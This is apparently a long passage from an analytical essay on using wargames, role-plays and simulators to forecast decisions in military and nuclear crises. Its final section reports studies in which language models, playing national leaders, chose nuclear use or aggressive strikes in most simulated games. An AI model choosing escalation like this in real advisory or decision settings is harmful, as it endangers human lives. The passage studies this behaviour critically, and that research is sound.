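Other players were much more reluctant. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied the declassified records of 26 games that American officials, officers and other experts played between 1958 and 1972. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), he found that the players were unwilling to cross the nuclear threshold, whether or not the opponent had nuclear weapons. He compared this finding with several explanations for the absence of nuclear war since 1945, including fear of retaliation, doubts about the weapons' military usefulness and concern for the country's reputation.

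His players and the presidents in the Nuclear Biscuit seem to belong to different species, but they were hardly playing the same game.

| | Nuclear Biscuit | Iran survey | Cold War games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Respond to a reported attack | Use nuclear weapons first | Mostly whether to use them first |
| Time | 15 minutes | No countdown | Usually days |
| Options | Three strikes | One or two strikes, or the ground war | Teams wrote their own orders |
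| Players | Students and policy professionals, alone | Members of the public, alone | Officials, officers and experts, in teams |
| Result | Most launched | 28 to 40 per cent chose a strike | Great reluctance |

Because the two differ in four ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The Iran survey helps a little because it shares features with both. Like the Cold War players, its respondents had to decide whether to start a nuclear war, had no time limit, and mostly refused. But they were members of the public answering alone, so restraint in such a situation does not depend entirely on expertise or on having a colleague who objects.

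There are other reasons to treat first use and response as separate decisions. Smetana and Vranka surveyed British parliamentarians and American and British government employees in 2025. Information about public opinion changed their views on using nuclear weapons first, but the evidence that it changed their views on retaliation was mixed. Anger may also matter more after an attack. Post and his co-authors asked a military sample to imagine a serious escalation against the United States. In that sample, 89 per cent expected to feel high levels of anger and only 29 per cent expected high levels of fear. Post and his co-authors cite research in which angry people took greater risks. However, the participants were predicting their own feelings, and some who expected to be angry might be afraid instead in a real crisis.

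The "no launch" survey provides direct evidence about how the list of options affects people's choices. The evidence about time limits is less direct, because the clearest test had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Researchers could settle much of this by running the Nuclear Biscuit simulation in four versions, giving people either 15 minutes or two hours, with or without a visible option to wait.

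For now, forecasters should expect more restraint from leaders when using nuclear weapons would mean starting a nuclear war, when they have days to debate the decision, and when they can come up with their own options. Pauly's games are weak evidence that a leader who believes missiles will hit in 15 minutes would show the same restraint.

### Games with AI in the scenario

None of these studies involved AI. RAND, a research organisation that works extensively for the US armed forces, made AI central to a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues report that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve, much as a government might move an aircraft carrier. The researchers concluded that crewed ships and aircraft may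 deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because risking sailors shows more commitment than risking a drone.

The change of settings is the most useful finding for a forecast, because the players thought of it and carried it out. It also suggests a danger, since an enemy may not notice that a ship has switched from human approval to automatic fire, or may mistake the switch for preparation to attack. The unintended escalation is weaker evidence, because no such machines had fought each other and someone had to decide how they would behave in the game.

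The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in early 2023, described in its paper *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organisers divided the players at random into two groups in separate rooms. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. The other group knew that Purple had AI, but not how Purple used it.

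The game had three rounds. Players first responded to a crisis by choosing three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base, killing four of Green's advisers, and players chose a military response and which part of Purple's command network to attack. In the last round, Purple hit early-warning radars and bomber bases and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Purple followed a script and escalated regardless of what the players did.

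Most comparisons between the groups showed no statistically significant difference, including those of the mix and severity of measures in the crisis, the choice of targets and the players' estimates of nuclear risk. The exception was the last round, when players who did not know how Purple used AI chose more aggressive conventional attacks. They spoke of "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that a hard blow would make up for what they did not know.

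CSIS takes the general lack of difference between the groups as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and states that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The design can't support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI and the games tested only the effect of knowing about it. With just 29 people, who had talked things over in their rooms, even a substantial difference could easily have gone undetected. CSIS calls for more observations and a version in which the rival has no AI.

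The one significant result calls for similar caution because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If there were no real effects, and the comparisons were independent with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶). The result is still plausible, because there was a hint of the same behaviour in the first round. Mid-level measures, which players used to test Purple's reactions, made up 60 per cent of choices in the group without the estimate and 36 per cent in the group with it.

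The players' discussions may be more useful than the statistics. Players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to disrupt the systems that advised its leaders, to slow the crisis down and give people time to think. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would deprive its software of new information and make its advice worse. Both ideas are reasonable, and a side that tried to slow the crisis this way could end up making the advice worse. Because Purple's moves were fixed in advance, the games could not show which would happen.

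The RAND and CSIS findings conflict less than they appear to. In RAND's game, machines acted, and events moved faster than people could keep up with. Players in the CSIS games mostly encountered AI by reading about it, and the people in the room made every decision at human speed.

Neither game made players decide whether to accept advice from a working AI system in the middle of a crisis. The Air Force's 2025 trials came closer, with real tools and experienced operators, but the Air Force did not publish how often the operators accepted a bad plan. In the Global Information Dominance Exercise, US commands practise running a crisis through an AI-supported network with people on the loop, and CSIS recommends expanding it to include civilian departments and allies. Organisers could give some teams a recommendation from a staff officer and others the same recommendation from software, make some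 of the advice wrong, and record who asked to see the evidence. Forty games with each kind of adviser would detect only a very large difference between the two groups, and would require senior officials to play 80 games in total.

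## Do people act in reality as they did in the simulation?

Most players of the Nuclear Biscuit launched their missiles, while the officials in Pauly's Cold War games were very reluctant to use theirs. A forecaster can use these results only if people would do roughly the same in a real crisis. External validity is the degree to which behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the situation it represents.

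A game can have external validity for one purpose and lack it for another. A game that teaches cadets how a blockade works may be useless for forecasting whether a president would order one. *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project* (Thorson, 1974) appraises a large simulation of world politics and takes up the political scientist Charles Hermann's argument that validity depends on the game's purpose, the standard of comparison and whether human players take part.

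### Why they might act differently

Nobody dies in a game, so players may be more reckless than real leaders. They may also be more restrained, since no real enemy has killed their soldiers and no angry public is demanding a response. The officials Pauly studied held back even though a nuclear strike would have had no real consequences for them. There is therefore good reason to distrust the rate at which players escalate, but the lack of real deaths does not show whether that rate is too high or too low.

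Players also know that they are in a game. Some may try a bold move out of curiosity, and others may behave nobly because colleagues are watching. But *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) argues that immersion and competition give wargames more ecological validity than surveys, meaning that the setting is closer to the real one. Unlike a survey respondent, a player faces an opponent who can exploit mistakes, and an officer who loses a fleet in front of superiors suffers real embarrassment. Still, a lifelike setting doesn't guarantee that players will decide as they would in reality, and competition could distort their decisions if they care more about winning than a government would.

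The players in a simulation are usually not the people who will make the real decisions, though this may matter less than it seems. In *Role Playing*, a guide to forecasting decisions by having people act them out, Armstrong (2001) concludes from the little evidence available that casting is not critical. He cites a 1977 review of political role-playing in which experts and novices produced similar results.

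Finally, designers choose the options and often the enemy's moves. An article in Lawfare warns that umpires' rulings could push a game towards the result its sponsor wants, and proposes controlled experiments as the remedy. Experiments would only partly solve the problem, because if the designers have made the enemy too aggressive, players in every version of the game face the same aggressive enemy. The comparison between versions may still be valid, but the rate of escalation in each will be wrong. Armstrong suggests having several researchers describe the situation independently and dividing the players among their descriptions, which would at least show how much the wording matters.

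### One mouse or five

Researchers can test the effect of real stakes by giving one group a hypothetical choice and another group the same choice for real. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) did this with 275 students at Ghent University. In the real version, each of 192 students saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. An experimenter explained that a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. The other 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

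Among the students who only read about the scenario, 34 per cent chose not to press, compared with 16 per cent of those facing real mice. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly lie between about 7 and 29 percentage points. Most people in both groups pressed, so the hypothetical answers matched the majority's real choice but overestimated how many people would refuse.

Imaginary dilemmas were much worse at predicting what individual students would do. Every student had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. These ratings helped to predict the hypothetical choice about the mice, but had no detectable connection with the real one. Questionnaires on empathy and psychopathy did not predict the real choice either. The ratings did measure something real about the students, because they predicted how much students doubted their decision and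 how uncomfortable they felt.

Bialek and colleagues (2019) rejected the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that they had published similar comparisons in 2014 and 2015 that did not use mice or shocks.

The design also makes it unclear what caused the gap. Besides facing real mice, the students in the laboratory had a running clock and an experimenter behind them, which the other group did not. The other group answered the mouse question after ten similar ones, which may have encouraged consistent answers and made the ratings look more predictive than they were. The "real" version was only half convincing, because the students in it were on average 55 per cent sure that no shock would come.

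Even so, students were more willing to redirect the shock when they thought it might really hurt a mouse, which counts against the assumption that real stakes make people more hesitant to cause harm. Bostyn and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and others, in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money in reality than in a hypothetical scenario. Neither experiment involved an enemy who could retaliate, so neither can show whether a commander would fire more readily in war than in a game.

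### Replaying July 1914

In the summer of 1961, Charles and Margaret Hermann tried to reproduce a real crisis by having students act as European leaders in the weeks before the First World War (*An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, Hermann and Hermann, 1967). They disguised the countries and gave the students a history, policy statements, personality sketches and reworded versions of the real diplomatic messages.

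To find players who resembled the leaders, the Hermanns identified each leader's traits from historical material and used personality tests to match students to those traits. They also had to decide who the real decision-makers were. For France they included Philippe Berthelot, an official without authority to bind his government, because the president and premier were visiting Russia and the acting foreign minister relied heavily on him. A game designer preparing for a future crisis would have to guess who the decision-makers would be.

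The matching was rough. The Hermanns had only a small sample of material on each leader, and no second person checked their coding, so they called the traits tentative approximations. The disguise was also imperfect. Six of the nine messengers who carried notes between the players reported a similarity to the First World War, and one apparently mentioned it to several players near the end of a run. A player who recognises the events of 1914 knows their outcome and may try to change it.

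The Hermanns ran the game only twice and warned that this could illustrate a method but not validate the simulation. More runs would not have fully solved the problem, because the real crisis happened only once. If the chance of war in July 1914 was really 50 per cent, two runs of a perfect simulation would both end in peace one time in four. The outcomes of two runs therefore could not show whether the players behaved like the leaders, even if both ended the same way.

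To get round this, the Hermanns compared smaller things than war or peace, such as how much hostility the messages expressed. Each run produces many messages, so there is more to compare. But a simulation could reproduce the tone of the messages and still get the final decision wrong.

### Acting out a dispute to predict it

Another solution is to use many different crises and count how often role-players reach the same decision as the real parties. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) combined new experiments with earlier ones by Armstrong, covering six real disputes. These included artists protesting to a government for financial support, American football players arguing with team owners over revenue, and nurses striking over pay.

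The role-play participants, most of them students, each read about one role and then about the dispute. They met the people playing the other roles and negotiated, usually for up to an hour. At the end they selected the decision they had reached from a list. Other participants read the same material and simply judged what had happened. Green also sent the material to experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, and 21 of them made forecasts.

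| Dispute | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel plant investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company's policy | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

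*(Percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.)*

On average, role-players matched the real decision more than twice as often as people who only read about the dispute. They knew they were acting and had nothing at stake, so pretended behaviour can still help forecast real decisions. Careful casting made little difference in the steel case. Five of the eight groups with "natural leaders" as chairman and numerate students in the financial roles made the correct decision, compared with five of the other nine.

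The choice of disputes may exaggerate role-play's advantage. Armstrong himself warns that researchers looking back may pick cases whose outcomes would surprise an expert. In the first two disputes, unaided judges did far worse than random guessing, which suggests that the outcomes were surprising. Without those two, role-play still has a clear lead, with an average accuracy of about 69 per cent, compared with about 46 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for unaided judgement.

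Much of the data came from Armstrong, who had long recommended role-playing. He also reviewed Green's results in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002), arguing that flaws in the design had favoured the game theorists. It is therefore useful that the main result held when Green added more disputes. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), role-players matched 62 per cent of decisions across eight disputes. The game theorists' small lead over students disappeared, with theorists matching 31 per cent and students 32 per cent.

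Interaction between the players apparently made role-playing more accurate. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked people to think through each party's position without acting it out. Novices' predictions were right 33 per cent of the time and experts' 31 per cent, when chance alone would give 28 per cent. Groups who played the roles were right 60 per cent of the time. An intelligence analyst may therefore gain very little from imagining being an enemy commander, while a group that argues the matter out as the two sides may gain a lot. The result is also a reason to doubt predictions from solitary simulations such as the Nuclear Biscuit, at least for crises in which leaders respond to one another.

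None of Green's first six disputes was a war. The later research included a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. These cases resemble the problem of a government trying to predict whether an enemy will accept a ceasefire. They provide little evidence about how an operator with 30 seconds to identify an aircraft would act, because the operator has nobody to negotiate with.

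Role-play also seems to lose its advantage when many parties are involved. Washington and Lee University has long held mock conventions to predict which presidential candidate a US party will nominate. Armstrong was able to compare these conventions with opinion polls for 12 nominations, and each method was right eight times. A war involving a dozen allies and armed groups may resemble a convention more than a pay dispute.

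### What games foresaw and what their sponsors accepted

The results of some military games have famously matched what happened later. In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two games about Vietnam in a series called SIGMA. Senior officials, including the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force's chief, General Curtis LeMay, took part in the second. The players on the American side bombed North Vietnam, but the North kept supporting the war in the South. The real bombing campaign began in March 1965 and lasted more than three years, and the North did not give in.

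Armstrong, drawing on the journalist David Halberstam, describes role-playing by senior officers who concluded that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing at all would be better. Events support the first conclusion, but the second remains untested because nobody knows how the war would have gone without the bombing.

President Lyndon Johnson's government chose limited bombing anyway. An official could reasonably have discounted the game, because Americans had played the North Vietnamese and might have made them too stubborn. George Ball, a senior State Department official, gave a similar warning in a memorandum that October, so it is unclear how much the games added to what sceptics already believed.

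Japan's navy rehearsed its attack on Midway in a war game in May 1942. The best-known account comes from the naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, though historians have since found Fuchida unreliable on parts of the battle. In their account, American bombers based on the island attacked the Japanese carriers in the game. Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice and awarded nine hits, which sank the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the presiding officer, cut the hits to three, so only the Kaga sank, and it reappeared in the next part of the game. A month later, Japan lost both carriers and two others in the real battle.

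The island's bombers did not hit a single Japanese carrier in the battle, so Ugaki's ruling was closer to the real result than the dice were. This complicates the account often given, in which the officers refused to see the truth. The game correctly showed that the Japanese carriers were vulnerable, but not which aircraft would sink them. Aircraft from American carriers sank all four. Reviving the Kaga was also defensible if the aim was to rehearse the next operation. The mistake was to rehearse it without also asking what the fleet would do if it lost its carriers.

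Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise that cost about $250 million, raised the same difficulty. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy, a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers put the ships back into the exercise. They later restricted what his forces could do, and he stepped down in protest.

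General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended refloating the ships because thousands of people would otherwise have had nothing to do for the rest of the exercise. This is a fair reason to restart, but it does not justify treating the second result as a test of American plans, because the organisers had limited the enemy's ability to upset them. The first result is not a proven forecast either, because Iraq did not attack the fleet in this way when the United States invaded the following year.

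Players can also reject their own forecast. Green describes a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, whose executives role-played their competitors in a new market. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from how they thought competitors would behave. A manager later admitted that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

People still tell all these stories because something memorable followed. Armed forces have played thousands of games, and most have left no trace outside an archive. If 1,000 games each had a 5 per cent chance of resembling a later event by luck, about 50 would look like impressive successes. Games about wars that never came are much less well known. *Plans, Pedagogy and Paper Wars*, a study of army games before the First World War, includes one that Germany's Field Marshal Alfred von Schlieffen played in 1905 for a possible war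 on a single front, against France, whereas in 1914 Germany went to war on two fronts. To estimate how often games are right, researchers would need a list of games and their predictions drawn up before the events.

### What flight simulators can show

Airlines and air forces know much more about how well their simulators work, because pilots fly real aircraft every day. Instructors can train one group in the simulator first, train another only in the aircraft, and count how many flying hours each group needs to reach the same standard:

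transfer ratio = flying hours saved ÷ hours spent in the simulator

If pupils normally need 45 hours in the aircraft, and those who first spend ten hours in the simulator need 40, each simulator hour saves half an hour in the air. Reviews of such studies in the 1970s found that this was about the typical saving, but the figures varied widely, and in a few cases the simulator made pupils slower to learn.

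Armed forces can measure whether a simulator teaches people to operate a console, but they can rarely check whether it predicts what they will do with it in war. A pilot makes thousands of landings, and each one shows within seconds whether the pilot did it well, but a ship's captain may never face a real missile, and a targeting officer may never find out whether a building was a barracks.

Even flight simulators are weaker guides to how pilots act in emergencies, which are rare and surprising. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with problems such as a stall and an engine failure. When a problem came as it did in their regular training, the pilots responded well and much alike. When the same pilots met the same problem unexpectedly, their responses varied far more and were often poor. A test that people expect can therefore make them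 look much more reliable than they are. Much military training has the same weakness, because crews know roughly which attack the instructors have planned.

### Why the direction may hold when the rate does not

Armstrong advises that if four out of five role-plays of a labour dispute end in a strike, the forecaster should predict an 80 per cent chance of a strike. Five sessions are too few for such precision, since four strikes are compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 99 per cent. More importantly, even 1,000 sessions would only measure how often players strike, and the forecaster would still have to assume that real workers strike as often.

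Forecasting the effect of a change requires a weaker assumption. Suppose that in a game 30 per cent of players launch when they have two hours to decide, and 60 per cent when they have 15 minutes. Suppose also that real leaders are more cautious, so that the odds of a launch are only a fifth as high:

real odds = game odds × *c*, with *c* = 1/5

| | Two hours | 15 minutes | Effect of the shorter deadline |
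|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Reality | 8% | 23% | +15 points |

The game badly overestimates how many leaders launch, and its effect is twice as large as the real one in percentage points. But it predicts the direction of the effect correctly, and would for any positive *c*, including one that made real leaders more aggressive than players.

This works only if *c* is the same for both deadlines. Suppose some frightened leaders with 15 minutes freeze and let the time run out, cutting the group's odds of launching to a twentieth of those in the game. About 7 per cent would then launch under the short deadline, compared with 8 per cent under the long one, and the effect would vanish. This possibility is worth taking seriously because threat affected trainees and experienced soldiers differently in Berkun's staged dangers.

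The best evidence that effects carry over from simulations to reality concerns who the players are. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) analysed 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. It also compared the groups' foreign policy opinions in surveys covering 43 years, and found that many of the differences came from elites' backgrounds, such as their education, more than from their expertise. Elites and the public can therefore start from different opinions and still respond to new information in much the same way.

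Kertzer's findings are strong evidence against the objection that students and members of the public cannot stand in for officials. But both groups were answering questions in a study, so the findings don't show how either would act when lives were at stake. The West Point cadets are a further reason for caution, because the label about testing affected their answers much more than those of the young civilians.

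A forecaster should therefore trust the direction of an effect more when it has appeared in several groups and settings, and when there is no obvious reason fear would reverse it. The finding that people miss more errors when they have less information probably meets both conditions. The finding that people launch more often when they have less time may not meet the second, because fear could also make them freeze.

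### Exercises with faults that nobody announces

Armed forces could remove some of the difference between behaviour in simulations and in reality by testing people when they do not know a test is under way. Airports already do this with the staff who screen luggage. During ordinary shifts, with the usual boredom and queues, software inserts images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. It records whether the screener notices the threat, then reveals that it was fake.

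A military version could place a false track or an outdated target file in the data that operators see during a live exercise. The organisers would have to physically prevent the weapons from firing. They would also need the operators' general consent in advance, for instance to several unannounced faults during the year. Unlike Berkun's recruits, the operators would know they had agreed to be deceived, but not when it would happen.

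The share of files that contain planted faults strongly affects how careful reviewers appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. An exercise that puts a fault in every second file would collect data quickly but make reviewers look far more careful than they would be in war. At one fault per 100 files, organisers would need 10,000 reviews to see how reviewers handle 100 faults. If a reviewer handles 50 files in a shift, that is 200 shifts, which a large headquarters could manage over a few months.

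The organisers should log their own interventions as well as the operators' decisions. In the Midway war game and in Millennium Challenge, the organisers undid an initial loss. They can do this to keep an exercise going, but they should record the original result, the revised one and the reason for the change. The enemy team should write a separate account, because it knows which moves it was not allowed to make.

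Forecasters should record their predictions before the exercise starts, as probabilities for events that somebody can check. An entry might put the chance that a particular crew will fire on a planted false track at 20 per cent. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, averages the squared difference between each forecast and the result:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

The Brier score grades forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability given and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. One who gives ten events an 80 per cent chance, and sees eight of them happen, scores 0.16. A few striking wargames came to stand for all the others because people remembered only the good forecasts. Recording every forecast in advance prevents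 this.

The participants in such an exercise would still not fear for their lives. But if the same logging continued into a war, analysts could compare how often reviewers missed errors before and after the fighting began. This would measure, for the first time, how well an exercise had predicted behaviour in combat. Analysts would need to preserve the peacetime logs and forecasts unaltered, because once a war has begun, people will interpret the exercises with hindsight.

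## Can language models stand in for the people?

Detecting even a very large effect in a wargame may take 80 plays by senior officials, who have little free time. A language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT, can play the same game hundreds of times in a few hours. Researchers can then change one sentence of the scenario and run every game again without taking up more of the officials' time.

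Running more games removes only random error. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares the problem to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes every weighing wrong by the same amount. Suppose expert teams would open fire in 20 per cent of games and a model does so in 35 per cent. After 1,000 games, researchers would know the model's rate to within about three percentage points, but if they used it to estimate the experts' rate, they would still be wrong by about 15 points. A sample of 48 expert teams would usually come within 11 points of the experts' true rate.

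If researchers use a language model to forecast what people will do, any difference between the model's behaviour and human behaviour makes the forecast wrong. The same difference is worth discovering if a headquarters plans to ask the model for advice, because its officers need to know how the model behaves.

### A crisis near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study, is the most direct comparison of models with people. In it, 214 national security experts played a crisis between the United States and China in 48 teams, and language models then simulated teams playing the same game. The researchers described the members of the simulated teams using the backgrounds of the first 107 players, a number sometimes given as the study's total.

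The experts played deputy cabinet officials advising the president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd a US carrier group near Taiwan and fire on a helicopter. The group has a new AI defence system that can fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. The president wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

Each team first recommended when the ships could fire and how much to leave to the AI. The researchers randomly varied whether the system had been 70–85 or 95–99 per cent accurate in tests, and whether its crew had basic or thorough training. In the second move, the president had switched the system on regardless of the team's advice, and it had fired on militia boats, causing many casualties. Some teams learned that China was moving to take control of the waters around Taiwan, and others that it was calling for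 calm. The teams then chose from a list of military, diplomatic, economic and intelligence measures.

China's attitude significantly affected what the human teams chose, but the AI's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy, because an even split would put only about 24 teams at each level. It would be surprising if officials really gave a weapon that is wrong up to 30 per cent of the time as much freedom as one that is almost always right.

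The researchers ran 80 simulated games with each of three OpenAI models and compared them with the human teams.

| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, out of 21, chosen about as often as by human teams | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

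*(In the first row, "about as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant.)*

The first row overstates how closely the models match people, because with 48 human teams a real difference may not reach statistical significance. It also gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions, yet it was 23 percentage points more likely than either of the other models to order fire on Chinese vessels. The percentages in the other rows are high partly because the researchers classed many second-move measures as aggressive, including deterrence and gathering foreign intelligence.

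The models were more cautious than the experts in some ways and more aggressive in others. All three chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI select targets for a person to fire at. Like the human teams, all three models responded to China's attitude and not to the AI's accuracy. GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training, which had no clear effect on the human teams. These results give modest support for using models to forecast how people's choices shift with conditions, since only one of the three conditions clearly affected the human teams.

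### Pacifists and sociopaths

The researchers then described every member of a simulated team as a "strict pacifist", or every member as an "aggressive sociopath". Neither description significantly changed any model's choices. Real pacifists would presumably have played differently, so these models could not have shown how replacing a cautious commander with a reckless one would change a decision.

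The simulated discussions were also unlike human ones. Almost every player spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when the instructions stressed that the players had to argue their way to an agreement. The researchers could not simply leave the discussion out, because all three models chose more aggressive actions when it was longer. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' level of aggression, but they also chose more actions in total, which took them further from the human teams. Adjusting a model until it matches people on one measure can therefore make it match them less well on another.

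OpenAI has since released far more capable models, so these figures do not describe current ones. Lamparth and his colleagues expected the discussions to improve with better models, and GPT-4's were already better than GPT-3.5's. They published their code and most of their data, so others can compare a newer model with the same 48 human teams. But the newer model may have learned the published results during training, which would make it look better at predicting people than it is.

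### Twenty-one nuclear crises

More recent models escalated in almost every game of a widely reported nuclear simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 in all. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The action could differ from the announced intention.

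Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, which went on for 40 turns without a strike. (The 95 per cent in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is a different result, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.)

A game could count as "tactical use" without any nuclear strike. Payne gave each action a hidden score and counted a game if either side reached 450, the score for a limited nuclear strike, but two threats to destroy the enemy's cities scored higher, at 850 and 950. The simulation also included accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and occurred in 86 per cent of games. An accident could turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice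 because an accident replaced a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 and once because Gemini chose it deliberately.

The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for more once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. These rules make it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight concessions. Some briefings also encouraged escalation. One told the players that whoever hesitated faced total annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

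People might also have escalated under these rules, but Payne ran no human teams to compare. The officials in Pauly's Cold War games were far more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than Payne's models, but they were playing different games. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

Deadlines produced the clearest change in behaviour. GPT-5.2 reached the threshold for tactical use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne suspects that training to please human raters made the model restrained, but that this restraint can give way when defeat is certain. The games with deadlines also had different stories, however, including the one about annihilation, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of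 the stories.

A deadline in Payne's games limited the number of turns, and the models went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first. The result therefore concerns players with no later chance to recover. It is weak evidence of how players act when they have to think fast, so it adds little to the evidence that leaders launch more readily when they are short of time.

### Who told the model to win?

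League and Dawson, researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar escalation when they set two models against each other in a border dispute. In their first version, the two nuclear-armed states demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. In the second, the researchers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

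They suggest that escalation may come more from the game's objectives than from the models. Their evidence is thin, since they ran each version only a few times. They also can't say why their first two versions ended so differently from Payne's games, because their players set their own goals and wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the models' training data. They argue that published nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve but has relatively little about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while the doubts officials express in private meetings never reach the training data.

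This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation if League and Dawson's first two results hold up, because a model's training does not change between games. The two explanations are compatible, since a model told to win may draw on coercive strategies in its training data, and a model without that instruction may be less likely to. League and Dawson propose testing this with one model and one scenario, varying whether players receive a goal and whether they choose from a list. It is odd that so much of the argument has gone ahead without this test, since a few hundred runs would be enough.

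Panda and Reddie have a more basic objection to using models as players. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement, including which intelligence a player ignores and how colleagues talk each other into or out of an attack. Games between models therefore provide data about models. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight. But they want to widen the definition of a wargame to include any decision-maker, because they expect people and AI to make future decisions together. Even if they are right, a forecaster would still need to know how often the people in such a team accept the model's advice, which games between models cannot show.

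### Models opposite human players

In other trials, models have played alongside or against people. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on one that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside experts on Russia commented on how realistic the model's play had been, but did not score it.

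Participants thought much of the model's behaviour resembled real Russian behaviour. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged film of the boarding to make Norway look like the aggressor. This mixture of pressure and deniability divided participants over whether to stand firm or hold back.

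The experts also found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, took a sudden disproportionate risk or reacted to humiliation, and its imaginary Russian state had none of the delays and corruption of the real one. It sometimes seemed to increase pressure regardless of what NATO did. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy.

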